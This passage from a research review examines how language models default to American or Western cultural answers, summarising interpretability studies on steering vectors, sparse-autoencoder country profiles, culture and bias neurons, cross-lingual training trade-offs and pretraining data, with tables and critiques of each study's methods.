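The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly the vector is added. Suppose a representation had only two numbers, and that prompts naming Turkey averaged (3, 1) while prompts that didn't name it averaged (1, 2). The vector would be the difference, (2, −1), and adding it to a representation of (1, 3) with $\alpha = 1$ would give (3, 2).

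In Gemma 2 9B, vectors made from English prompts also produced more local answers in the other languages, and subtracting them pushed answers towards the American option. The most useful result for the dispute comes from a vector made only from the questions about names. The researchers applied it to all four sets of questions. The share of the gap that it closed is

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{score with vector} - \text{score without country}}{\text{score with country} - \text{score without country}}$$

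| Questions | Country not named | Names vector added | Country named | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 60.7% | 74.8% | 90.9% | 47% |
| Cities | 42.6% | 66.7% | 100% | 42% |
| Written by o1-preview | 55.7% | 63.5% | 78.6% | 34% |
| CulturalBench | 75.2% | 76.9% | 86.0% | 16% |

The shares are calculated from the published scores. A vector made from guesses about people's names closed a third of the gap on the o1-preview questions, even though it has no obvious connection to questions about drinks or laws. This is good evidence that several subjects share a component. The CulturalBench result is much weaker. The gain was 1.7 points on 1,368 questions, and each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the gain could be due to chance.

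Veselovsky and colleagues call this kind of steering "task agnostic". The term fits how the vector is made, since a vector made from all four sets in translation did no better on the o1-preview questions (21%) or on CulturalBench (16%), though it did better on cities (65%). But the effect of steering varied by task, and was about three times as large on names as on CulturalBench. Most of the gap also remained in every set, and that remainder could be specific to each subject.

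All four sets are multiple choice, so moving between them changes the subject more than the task. The researchers also tried steering on open-ended requests, which is a harder test of transfer. When asked for a recipe for a local dish, Gemma 2 9B gave a Tuscan bread soup, but with the American vector it gave Texas chili. In four of five languages, GPT-4o rated the steered texts as more faithful to the culture than texts written from prompts that named a country. It also rated them as less stereotypical in four of five. Several of these differences were within the margin of error, and no human readers checked the ratings.

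The vectors were also imprecise. With the Turkish vector, the model described a Levantine dance and a Syrian dip, and with the Bangladeshi one, a dance from southern India. These mix-ups suggest that the model's representations of related cultures overlap.

### A direction shared by all cultures

Veselovsky and colleagues tested whether each country's vector contains more than facts about that country. For each of five countries, they averaged the vectors of the other four and added this "universal" vector to prompts in the held-out country's language. The share of local answers rose for all five countries, from 55% to 69% for Russia.

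The universal vector may only represent "not American". With two options, one of them American, such a vector would raise the score for Bangladesh, France, Russia and Turkey. The best settings for the United States give some support to this explanation, because the vector helped most there when the researchers subtracted it, as would be expected of a "not American" vector.

They therefore repeated the test with five options, one from each country, where random choice would give 20%.

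| Country | Country not named | Universal vector | Country's own vector | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 41.8% | 53.7% | 71.9% | 86.3% |
| France | 23.3% | 29.2% | 30.8% | 86.0% |
| Russia | 28.6% | 56.5% | 54.2% | 91.4% |
| Turkey | 28.5% | 44.1% | 52.6% | 84.1% |
| United States | 21.9% | 37.1% | 59.6% | 84.8% |

This time, adding the universal vector increased American answers to the American questions from 21.9% to 37.1%. This suggests that part of the vector encodes something like "answer for the place this prompt suggests", with the prompt's language supplying the place. A vector that encoded only "not American" would have reduced American answers. For Russia, the universal vector did slightly better than the Russian one.

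The researchers tried 35 combinations of layer and strength for each country and kept the best, so a small gain such as France's may come from the search. They describe their evidence for a universal vector as preliminary.

A language vector is not a substitute for a cultural context vector. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026), an entry in a research competition on cultural knowledge, steered several multilingual models with language vectors. The best gain was 1.5 percentage points, and some settings made the answers worse. Veselovsky and colleagues also got weaker results when they made the vector by subtracting English prompts from translated ones.

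Values may be harder to steer than facts. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) compared its own method with using one fixed vector per country in Microsoft's Phi-4. It suggests that a single direction is a poor match for a target with six attributes, which may need different adjustments in different scenarios, but adds that a more thorough search might find a better direction.

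### Country profiles from internal features

A steering vector changes a model's answer, but people can't tell from the vector which ideas it contains. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (March 2026), Khanuja, Liu and colleagues tried to build vectors from parts that people can interpret. They used *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that convert each of the model's internal representations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature often corresponds to something people can name, such as olive oil, whereas a single number in the original representation usually responds to many unrelated things.

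The researchers ran 4,334 statements about 22 countries through Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They kept the features whose activity best predicted the country. A country's profile is the average activity of those features over its statements. To steer towards a country, they took the difference between its profile and the average profile of the others,

$$\delta = p_{\text{target}} - \bar{p}_{\text{others}}$$

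and converted $\delta$ back into a vector that they could add to the model's representations.

They illustrate the profiles with three invented features, for rice, baseball and tea. Japan's profile is (4.67, 0, 1.67), the American one is (0, 4.33, 0) and the British one is (0, 0, 5). Subtracting the average of the other two countries, (0, 2.17, 2.5), from Japan's profile gives the direction for Japan, (4.67, −2.17, −0.83). Tea is common in Japan, but steering towards Japan would turn the tea feature down because Britain's high score raises the average above Japan's. The method therefore favours features that distinguish a country over features that are typical of it.

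Some features match recognisable regions. One about olives and olive oil was active for Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey, and one about tea was active for 18 of the 22 countries. Russia's most distinctive features concerned sanctions and international politics. The profiles reflect how texts describe each country, and about half of the statements came from GPT-4.1, so the profiles may repeat outsiders' stereotypes.

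Khanuja and colleagues also used the profiles to measure defaults. When Gemma 2 9B responded to creative requests that named no country, 33.1% of its texts were closest to the American profile and 26.9% to the British one. The requests included a poem about a lonely lighthouse and a day in the life of an astronaut on Mars. The measure assigns every text to one of the 22 countries, even if the text has no cultural content, so these figures don't mean that 60% of the texts were about the United States or Britain.

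Two other language models evaluated the steering by comparing text produced by steering alone with text produced by a prompt containing "I am from" and the country's name. For Gemma 2 9B, the judges found the steered text more faithful to the culture in 48% of comparisons and the prompted text more faithful in 24%, with ties in the rest. The steered text included rarer cultural details in 53% of comparisons, and the prompted text did in 17%. When steering was combined with a named country, the judges found the result more faithful than text from the prompt alone in 55% of comparisons.

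These win rates are probably too high. For each country, the researchers chose the lowest steering strength that kept the text fluent and scored higher on culture than the prompt, then compared steering with that same kind of prompt. A judge asked to rate how faithful an explanation of photosynthesis is to Thai culture may also reward any mention of Thailand, even if a Thai reader would not want one.

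The results also varied by country. Steering alone won 19 of 25 comparisons for Thailand and lost three, but it won only five for Egypt and lost 11. When the prompt also named Egypt, steering won 13 and lost five. The features evidently affected the Egyptian texts, but they didn't identify the country well enough on their own. Still, profiles made from short factual statements changed how the models wrote stories and letters, which is further evidence that models use some of the same representations for different tasks.

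### Shared and separate neurons

Researchers can also look for a shared component by switching off parts of the model. In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) looked for individual units, or neurons, that support answers about many cultures. They identified these neurons using some of the categories in BLEnD, a test of everyday knowledge in different countries. Suppressing these neurons cut scores on cultural tests by up to 30%, while scores on general language tests barely changed.

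Yamamoto and colleagues report that in Gemma 3 12B, the damage extended to BLEnD categories they hadn't used to find the neurons, and to CulturalBench, the NormAd etiquette test and a test of values. This meets two of the conditions for evidence of a shared cause, since one change affected several tasks and left unrelated abilities mostly intact. But the result concerns the ability to answer cultural questions, and a model could rely on the same neurons to answer for every country without leaning toward American culture.

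Other neurons are specific to one culture. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) switched off neurons linked to a particular culture and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text about each culture. Predictions worsened mainly for text about the culture whose neurons were switched off. Neurons tied to that culture but not to its language accounted for about 76% of this effect. The two studies are compatible if a model uses some neurons for cultural questions in general and others for particular cultures.

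### Training languages to agree

Developers usually want a model to give the same answer in every language, as it should when asked what percentage of the human body is water. But some answers, such as the emergency phone number, depend on the country, and training a model to answer consistently across languages could teach it to give the American number everywhere.

Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, measured this trade-off in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 base model. They used Global MMLU, a translated test of academic knowledge, for answers that should agree across languages. They used BLEnD for answers that should differ, and removed the country names so that the language was the only clue to the country. The table gives average accuracy in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic.

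| Extra training | Academic knowledge | Local knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9% | 47.6% |
| Instructions translated into every language | 59.7% | 46.9% |
| Preference for replies in the question's language | 60.8% | 44.3% |
| Matching representations for translated sentences | 61.2% | 45.0% |

Every method improved academic knowledge and reduced local answers. Two of them cost more on local knowledge than they gained on academic knowledge.

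The researchers then made two steering vectors. One was the average difference between English questions and their translations, which pushes the model towards English. The other was the average difference between questions with and without the country, which pushes it towards local answers. The angle $\theta$ between two vectors $u$ and $v$ satisfies

$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

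When the two vectors are at 90 degrees, their cosine is zero, and moving along one doesn't change the model's position along the other. The vectors lay close to a single line in shallower layers, such as layer 20 of 48, but were nearly perpendicular by layer 28.

The angle alone is weak evidence, because these vectors contain thousands of numbers and two random directions in a space that large are almost always close to perpendicular. The change in the model's answers is more convincing. After training on translated instructions, adding the local vector at layer 28 raised local accuracy from 46.9% to 54.5%, while academic accuracy stayed at about 59.8%. At layer 20, the same method raised local accuracy only to 48.1%. A model can therefore give more local answers without losing what it gained from sharing knowledge across languages.

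Han and colleagues conclude that this training suppresses some local knowledge and permanently erases some. The claim of suppression has good support, since the local vector raised the model with the largest loss from 44.3% to 51.9%, well above the original model's 47.6%. But the vector raised the original model by the same amount, to 55.3%, so the trained model was 3.4 points behind both before and after steering. The vector helped both models use the language cue, but it didn't undo the damage from training. It is uncertain whether that damage is permanent, because a different intervention might recover the 3.4 points.

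The gains also depended on how well a language identifies a country. In the original model, the local vector added 12.7 points in Korean but only 2.4 in Arabic. Many countries use Arabic, but the correct answers came from Algeria, so an answer that suits Egypt would count as wrong.

### Defaults in newer models

Outside researchers can't patch or steer the leading commercial models because the internals are private, but they can test whether these models behave as the experiments on small models predict. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, on 44 questions whose answers vary by place, such as what the legal drinking age is or who the first president was. The models gave free-form answers in 12 languages, and no question named a country.

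In the 11 languages other than English, models gave the American answer in 50% of responses on average. Some of these answers were correct because other countries have the same drinking age or phone number as the United States, which would account for 26% of responses. The average excess was therefore 24 points, ranging from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 for Grok 4.

Most of the excess came from responses that still included a valid local answer. In 17.5% of responses, the model gave the correct local answer and added the American one without being asked. In 8.7%, it chose an answer that is valid both in the United States and in one country where people speak the language, such as 911 for a question in Spanish. In 6.5%, it gave the American answer instead of the local one. Recent large models thus still default towards the United States, but the local fact is usually available as well.

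Models still gave some American answers when the prompt named the place. Among models that answered more than 70% of these prompts correctly, the more accurate ones gave the American answer in a larger share of their errors. Mor-Lan and colleagues take this as a sign that the American default is more persistent than ordinary mistakes, which become rarer as models improve.

*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) distinguishes what a model can infer about a user from how it uses that information. In the test conversations, the user gives clues about their background, such as the name of a French shop, and then asks the model to read a thermometer in a picture. The model should answer in Celsius if the user seems to be French and in Fahrenheit if they seem to be American. The models tested included Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL.

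After one hint, the best model in each family could identify the country about 80% of the time, and after two hints nearly always. Their choice of units improved much more slowly. When the models were instructed to infer the user's background before answering, their choice of units became about as accurate as their identification of the country. Both pieces of knowledge were available, but the models often failed to connect them unless prompted.

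With no hints, these models' defaults did not all fit one kind of user. When they guessed a country, they most often chose the United States, and they gave prices in dollars, but they usually gave measurements in metric units, which Americans rarely use. Miao and colleagues suggest that the defaults partly follow how often each unit appears in text. They found that "USD" was about twice as common in a large web collection as the other currencies in their test combined.

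The results fit the view that models share knowledge across tasks but use it selectively. Much of the bias in these tests comes from which knowledge a model uses by default when no country is named. Part of that choice is shared across tasks, since a vector made from names also shifts answers about cities, food and customs. The overlap is far from complete, and the estimates of its size come from small open models, mostly from the Gemma family, answering multiple-choice questions in five or six languages. Studies of newer models confirm that the defaults remain, but they examine only the answers, so they don't show whether one internal component produces them.

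## Biased associations inside the model and their link to its answers

Researchers can also have a model put its own representations into words. In *Entangled in Representations*, Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built Culturescope, a method that uses this approach to list the ideas a model connects with each culture. They were looking for *cultural flattening*, in which a model describes one culture with the features of another. For example, a model might name Yutnori, a Korean board game, as a popular family game in China.

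### From an answer to a list of concepts

Culturescope starts with an ordinary question. In the paper's example, the question is where people from Greece most like to go on holiday within their country, and the model answers "Zakynthos". At each layer $j$, the researchers add up the representations of the answer's nouns and verbs:

$$h_*^{(j)} = \sum_i w_i\, h_i^{(j)}$$

where $w_i$ is 1 for a noun or verb and 0 for any other token. They then give the same model a second prompt, which asks for associated words, offers a few sample lists and ends with the letter "x". Activation patching replaces the representation of that "x" with $h_*^{(j)}$, and the model continues the list. For Zakynthos, the lists included Santorini, Crete and Athens, but also Turkey and Istanbul.

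Some of the listed concepts have nothing to do with the question. To remove them, the researchers use a separate language model to measure how similar each concept is to the question, and keep only those with above-average similarity.

### The cultural flattening score

The score rests on how distinctive each concept is for each culture. Let $g_{k,y}$ be the number of times concept $k$ appears in the lists for culture $y$, $N_y$ the number of entries in those lists, and $N$ the number of entries for all cultures. If every culture mentioned the concept at the same rate, the expected count for $y$ would be

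$$E_{k,y} = \frac{N_y \sum_{y'} g_{k,y'}}{N}$$

The concept's distinctiveness for $y$ depends on how far the real count exceeds this:

$$\chi_{k,y} = \frac{\max(0,\; g_{k,y} - E_{k,y})^2}{E_{k,y}}$$

The flattening score from a target culture $t$ to a source culture $s$ adds up the target's distinctiveness over all concepts that are also distinctive for the source:

$$F(t \to s) = \sum_k \chi_{k,t}\,\mathbf{1}[\chi_{k,s} \neq 0]$$

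Suppose the lists contain 1,000 entries, with 100 for China, 100 for South Korea and 800 for other cultures. The counts below are invented.

| Concept | China | South Korea | Others | Expected in China, and in South Korea | Distinctiveness for China | Distinctiveness for South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chopsticks | 12 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 50 | 8 |
| Mahjong | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 81 | 0 |
| Yutnori | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 81 |

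Only chopsticks are distinctive for both countries, so the score from China to South Korea is 50 and the score from South Korea to China is 8. The two directions differ because the formula adds up the target's distinctiveness but only checks whether the source's is above zero. The calculation needs data from other cultures because, with only two, any concept above its expected count in one would be below it in the other, and every score would be zero.

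The example also shows that a high score doesn't necessarily mean the model has made a mistake, since people in both countries do use chopsticks. The score is also a sum rather than a share, so a culture with fewer listed concepts will tend to score lower even if the model confuses it with its neighbours just as often.

### Results for 14 cultures

Yu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Aya Expanse 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, all from 2024. Links between neighbouring countries often scored high, such as those from China to South Korea and from Iran to Azerbaijan. Links to the United States and the United Kingdom were weak. These weak links are not evidence against a general Western tilt, because the score discounts concepts that appear everywhere, which would include any Western features a model attaches to every culture.

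Assam, Azerbaijan and Ethiopia had only weak links. The researchers conclude that cultures with few resources are less susceptible to flattening, probably because the models know little about them. But these cultures also produced fewer concepts, which by itself lowers the score.

A separate check used multiple-choice questions from BLEnD. Each question had one correct answer and three wrong ones that were correct for other cultures. In one version, the wrong answers came from a high-, a medium- and a low-resource culture. In the other, one wrong answer came from the same region and two from elsewhere. The table shows how often the models chose the wrong answer that the researchers expected to be tempting, and then the average for the other two wrong answers.

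| Model | Tempting answer from | All cultures | Low-resource cultures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | High-resource culture | 19% / 18% | 21% / 19% |
| Aya Expanse | High-resource culture | 18% / 16% | 20% / 19% |
| Qwen2.5 | High-resource culture | 20% / 16% | 21% / 17% |
| Llama 3.1 | Same region | 20% / 18% | 19% / 21% |
| Aya Expanse | Same region | 19% / 17% | 19% / 19% |
| Qwen2.5 | Same region | 20% / 16% | 21% / 18% |

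The preference for the tempting answer was small, at one to four percentage points across all cultures. For low-resource cultures, it was statistically significant only in Qwen2.5, which the researchers take as support for their conclusion. However, only 1,077 of the 5,050 questions in the high-resource version were about low-resource cultures, so a preference of the same size was harder to detect. In that version, Llama's preference was at least as large for low-resource cultures as for all cultures together. All three models also chose the high-resource answer slightly more often when the question was about a low-resource culture.

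The regional version supports the conclusion more strongly, since Llama and Aya showed no preference for the neighbour's answer. But some of the neighbours were not very close. Assam was paired only with Indonesia, which the study placed in South Asia, whereas South Korea was paired only with China.

"High-resource" is also a poor substitute for "Western". The label describes how much data exists for a country's main language, and the high-resource group contained Algeria, China, Iran and Mexico as well as Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. A preference for answers from this group is therefore not necessarily a Western bias.

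### Testing the method

Yu and colleagues checked that the lists depend on the representation they copied. When they inserted random noise instead, the similarity between Llama's concepts and the question fell from 0.33 to 0.15. Adding the listed concepts to the prompt raised Llama's accuracy on BLEnD from 48.5% to 54.6%, with smaller gains for the other models. Adding the concepts lowered Llama's accuracy from 71.3% to 65.2% on a test of picking out named items from social media posts.

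These checks don't show that the model used the concepts when it answered. The model writes the lists afterwards, in response to a second prompt. If the copied representation only conveys that the answer was "Zakynthos", the model could list Greek islands as it would for someone who typed that word. Comparing the lists with ones made from the typed word would test this, but the researchers didn't make that comparison.

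Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, ran a similar comparison on Patchscopes, the technique that Culturescope adapts. They used six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or a food's country of origin. Llama 3.1 8B got 64% right when it read the text, but 38% when it worked from a copied representation. They also trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the representations, and the reconstructed text was enough to match Patchscopes for about half of the kinds of fact.

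When one model was used to describe another's representations, the descriptions often reflected information stored in the first model. Culturescope avoids this problem by using the same model for both roles, but it still can't separate information stored in the model from information used to produce the answer. It also drew many of its relevant concepts from early layers. Khanuja and colleagues found that features in early layers capture words that mark identity, while later ones encode richer cultural meaning. Some of Culturescope's concept lists may therefore reflect the words of the answer more than the associations behind it.

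Yu and colleagues also measured attention weights, which control how much information one token takes from another. When the models wrongly answered questions about low-resource cultures, they gave more attention to options from high-resource cultures than to options from other low-resource cultures. The evidence that they favoured Western options in particular was weaker. For questions about Asia, only 2 of 18 comparisons with Western options were significant at the 5% level, where about one would be expected by chance. Three of another six comparisons, labelled as European but probably about Africa, were also significant.

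A high attention weight does not prove that an option influenced the answer. Later layers may not use the information, or the model may attend to an option because it is already about to choose it. To test whether the option influenced the answer, researchers would have to block attention to it and see whether the answer changes.

### Recognising a culture and naming its gods

A model might distinguish cultures well internally and still give poor answers. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, 2026) tested this on 18 open models with 1 to 34 billion parameters, including the recent Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. The test covered 27 mythological roles, such as the supreme sky god, in ten cultures.

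Researchers trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's representations, to identify a figure's culture from a sentence that gave only the figure's name and role. The probes were right 79% of the time on average, compared with 10% for random guessing. When asked to name the figure for a given culture and role, the models were right 26% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models distinguish the cultures internally but lose the distinction when they produce words.

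Part of the gap arises because the probe receives the name, while the model has to recall it. A classifier using only the spelling of the names reached 60%. When the models only had to choose among ten names, their average rose to 67%, and the larger Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 models reached 93% to 96%. These larger models recalled only 35% to 43% of the names unaided. Much of the missing knowledge was therefore available to them, but people also recognise many names they can't recall.

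The wrong answers give mixed evidence of a dominant default. When a model failed on all five wordings of a question, its five answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time, which looks more like guessing than a habit of answering "Zeus". But when the models chose the wrong name for a Roman figure from a list, they picked the Greek counterpart 49% of the time, compared with about 11% expected by chance. The researchers conjecture that their findings extend beyond folklore.

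### Hidden differences in how models rate users

Researchers have studied the link between bias inside a model and bias in its answers more closely for gender, race and other social groups than for culture. The next three studies are about such groups, so they apply to cultural bias only by analogy.

Earlier results conflict on whether bias inside a model is linked to bias in its answers. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) describes a 2021 comparison across hundreds of models that found no reliable correlation between measures of the two. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reviews studies on both sides, some of which found stronger links in models adapted through prompts. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used the same kind of measure for both kinds of bias and found that biases in pretrained models can carry over to later tasks.

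Some of the disagreement may come from artificial tests. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) measured how well probes rank biased text above unbiased text, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes scored 1.0 on artificial pairs but only 0.55 to 0.75 on realistic text.

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, measured both kinds of bias in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They wrote sentences in which a user sounds like an expert, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and others in which the user sounds like a novice. The difference between the average representations of the two sets is a vector $e$. A user's expertise score is how far the representation $h$ of the prompt's last token extends in that direction:

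$$E = h \cdot \frac{e}{\lVert e \rVert}$$

The researchers then asked questions from 20 occupations and added a remark about the user, such as "I'm a woman". As one would hope, the score was higher for people in the relevant occupation and for adults than for children. But Gemma-2-2B also gave higher scores to White and Black users than to Hispanic and Asian users, and Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to low-income, Hispanic and Black users. Adding the user's occupation generally reduced these differences.

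To measure bias in the model's answers, the researchers calculated each answer's reading level from word length, sentence length and the share of difficult words. The reading level hardly changed with race or gender, but high-income users got more complex answers than low-income users. The researchers conclude that tests of behaviour can miss biases inside the model.

The evidence for this is suggestive, but reading level is only one feature of an answer, and advice can be condescending without using shorter words. Words such as "Hispanic" and "White" may also shift the expertise score for reasons unrelated to competence. The differences inside the model may also be too small to affect its answers. Steering the model by exactly the difference between two groups would test whether that difference changes the reading level.

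A hiring task gives the clearest evidence that the vector affects decisions. The models judged 111 résumés for an IT job, with names that signalled different races and genders. Adding the vector raised Gemma-2-2B's hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 25%. Without steering, hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups. The paper's main text calls this another hidden bias, but its appendix reports no significant differences in the expertise scores either. For Gemma-2-2B, the group averages ranged only from 34.91 to 35.07. The evidence for a hidden bias therefore comes from the occupational questions.

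### The same neurons in toxic text and medical notes

In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) looked for neurons related to race and ethnicity in toxic statements about minorities and in sentences from hospital notes. They trained probes to recognise the racial or ethnic group, then searched the final four layers for neurons whose output pointed in the same direction as the probe. They kept the neurons that clearly promoted words about the group.

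In Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, some of the same neurons appeared for both kinds of text. One Llama neuron promoted "Chinese", "China" and "Beijing". The researchers argue that models reuse such components across tasks and that they are not harmful in themselves. Bias arises when a model uses them for a task where race is irrelevant or where they lead to a wrong inference.

This overlap is weaker evidence of reuse than it seems. A neuron's output direction is fixed, so one that promotes "Chinese" is likely to appear in any search for neurons related to Asian people. Finding it in both tasks doesn't show that it affects what the model does in both.

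The researchers did test for an effect in one task. They asked the models to infer a patient's race from notes that mentioned only a language or country. Russian was the most common language among the White patients. Llama labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian, while Mistral's most common error was to label White patients as Black. The researchers then reversed the effect of selected neurons on the cases the models had got wrong. This corrected all the targeted errors in Qwen, about 80% in Llama and 75% in Mistral.

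These figures overstate how well the method would work in general. The task had only three labels, so suppressing "Asian" makes "White" more likely even if the model doesn't process the note any more accurately. The neurons' activity also predicted errors poorly. In Qwen, the activity of neurons for explicitly Asian terms averaged 6.04 when the model correctly labelled White patients and 5.85 when it labelled them as Asian. The researchers didn't test whether the same intervention would change diagnoses, treatment advice or toxic text.

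### Overlap between languages and kinds of bias

If one internal component caused bias everywhere, the same neurons should contribute to it in every language and for every social group. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Olmo 3 7B. Their tests covered English, Chinese, German and Filipino, and seven kinds of bias, including gender, nationality and social class.

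Their prompts had a blank that the model could fill with a stereotypical word $d_1$ or a less stereotypical word $d_2$. For "____ are always too sensitive", these would be "women" and "men". To measure a neuron's contribution, they raised its activation from zero to its normal value $u$ in $m$ steps and added up the effect on the gap between the two probabilities:

$$\text{contribution} = \frac{u}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial\left[P\left(d_1 \mid \tfrac{k}{m}u\right) - P\left(d_2 \mid \tfrac{k}{m}u\right)\right]}{\partial u}$$

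The researchers identified the 500 neurons with the largest contributions, first for each language and then for each kind of bias. Any two languages had 6.6% to 30.6% of these neurons in common, compared with 11.4% to 80.8% for any two kinds of bias. They infer that the models store biases in different languages largely separately, while different kinds of bias rely on many of the same neurons.

Even the lowest overlap, 6.6%, is well above chance. Two random sets of 500 from Olmo's roughly 352,000 neurons would share about 0.14%. Chance overlap is actually higher because bias neurons cluster in the last layers, but it would still be under 2% if all of Llama's bias neurons were in its last two layers. The results therefore suggest that some bias neurons are shared but more are separate.

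The neurons identified may differ between languages partly because the languages use different words. The method identifies neurons that make one word more likely than another, and a model's last layers produce its final prediction of the next word. A neuron that promotes the English word "women" may not promote the Chinese word, even if the stereotype is the same in both languages. The Filipino data also covered only gender and sexuality, so its low overlap with the other languages could come from the narrower range of subjects. That narrower range can't explain why the overlap between English and Chinese was only moderate, at 30.6% in Llama, 20.6% in Gemma and 16.8% in Olmo.

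Some kinds of bias shared more neurons than others. In Llama, the neurons for disability bias overlapped with those for other kinds of bias by an average of 14%, compared with 39% for social class.

Switching off the neurons reduced a bias score by 85% in Llama, 26% in Olmo and 22% in Gemma. Llama's accuracy on general knowledge also fell, from 53.5% to 43.2%. The bias score is

$$s = (1 - \text{accuracy})\left(\frac{2\,n_{\text{biased}}}{n_{\text{not unknown}}} - 1\right)$$

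where accuracy is the share of ambiguous questions for which the model correctly chose "unknown", and the two counts cover its stereotypical answers and all its answers other than "unknown". A model that chose at random between the two people in a question would score zero, so some of Llama's improvement could come from damage to the model.

### A general association with a local effect

An association can be general even if its effect on answers is local. Suppose $s$ is the strength of an association inside the model, and $c_t$ is how much task $t$ relies on it. If the effect is roughly proportional, its contribution to bias in that task is

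$$b_t = c_t\, s$$

An association of strength $s = 10$ would add 5 points of bias to a task with $c_t = 0.5$ and none to a task with $c_t = 0$. Measuring only the association would not show which task it affects, and testing only the second task would make the model look unbiased. Halving $s$ would halve this part of the bias in every task, but changing one task's $c_t$ would affect only that task.

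Among the studies of social groups, Fuentes and Mueller provide the best evidence of this. They found that a single expertise vector affected both the complexity of answers and hiring decisions, by amounts that varied between models. The closest equivalents for culture are the vector that Veselovsky and colleagues made from names and the neurons that Yamamoto and colleagues switched off, each of which affected answers to several sets of cultural questions. To estimate $c_t$ for a cultural association, researchers would need to change the association by a fixed amount in one model and measure the effect on stories, advice and survey answers.

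## Which stages of training and deployment introduce the bias

Most tests of cultural bias use finished models, so they can't show when the bias entered. The stage matters because every later version of a model starts from its base model, so a bias from pretraining should reach every task. If the bias came from post-training, developers might be able to remove it by changing a much smaller dataset.

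The stage at which a bias enters does not reliably predict how widespread it will be. Bias from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can be pervasive, because SFT shapes almost every answer a chatbot gives. Pretraining can also cause narrow faults, such as trouble recognising Arab place names in Arabic but not in English.

### Arabic names that are also ordinary words

A common explanation for Western bias is that pretraining text contains too little about other cultures. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, found some support for this in OLMo-7B, a model whose training text is public. They compared the model's writing about food and clothing in 110 cultures with its training text. The model had memorised more dishes and garments for cultures that appeared often in that text, and none for some rare ones. It also tended to name very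 common items regardless of the culture in the prompt.

Naous and Xu (2025) show in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* that scarcity can't be the whole explanation. They extended the Arabic test described earlier to 58,086 Arab and Western items, each named in both Arabic and English. In one task, a model read a passage and had to pick out the item, such as the dish someone had cooked. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B.

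| Items | Arabic passages: Arab / Western | English passages: Arab / Western |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7% / 95.6% | 98.6% / 99.9% |
| Women's names | 63.4% / 77.4% | 99.9% / 99.1% |
| Sports clubs | 68.6% / 79.0% | 92.8% / 96.0% |
| Food | 84.1% / 84.7% | 95.8% / 98.2% |
| Drinks | 82.7% / 78.2% | 99.1% / 97.7% |

In Arabic, Western items had an advantage of up to 15 points, though Llama did better on Arab drinks than on Western ones. In English, the gap was never much more than three points. The model could recognise Arab places in English text, so its failures in Arabic must have a cause other than unfamiliarity with those places.

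Naous and Xu counted how often each name appears in mC4, a public collection of web text they used as a substitute for the models' undisclosed training data. Accuracy was often low for names with fewer than ten occurrences, as expected if scarce data were the cause, but it also fell for names with more than a million occurrences.

Many of these very frequent names are also ordinary Arabic words. The name of the dish *makloube*, for example, also means "flipped". A count of the written word includes its other uses, so a high count doesn't mean the model has read much about the dish. Western names rarely have this problem, because Arabic writers spell them by sound. Among the most frequent Arab places, the largest models got barely 70% right when the name had another meaning, while most models got close to 90% when it didn't.

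A name can also be spelled the same as a word in another language that uses the Arabic script. For example, the Moroccan town of Ouazzane is spelled like the Persian word for "weight". Accuracy was generally lower for Arab names that were more common in Persian, Urdu and related text, especially names of places and food.

The way text is split into tokens may make the problem worse. Tokenisers usually keep frequent words whole and split rarer ones into pieces. Models did worst on names that formed a single token, especially if the word had another meaning. Models with very large Arabic vocabularies, which keep more words whole, did worse on these names than models with medium-sized vocabularies. But the models also differ in size, age and training text, so training the same model with two different tokenisers would be a better test.

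These results fit the task-specific position better than the idea that models generally prefer the West. The fault affects how models recognize names in one script, and adding more Arabic text wouldn't necessarily fix it. The fault also can't explain why ChatGPT gave Barkin's friend American advice in fluent Indonesian.

### Adding a second language to pretraining

The mix of languages in pretraining can have broader effects. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 small models, each with 310 million parameters, to test whether learning another language changes how a model represents concepts in English. Some were trained only on English, and others on English plus one of eight other languages, including Chinese, Persian and German. All had the same design, tokeniser and source of English text.

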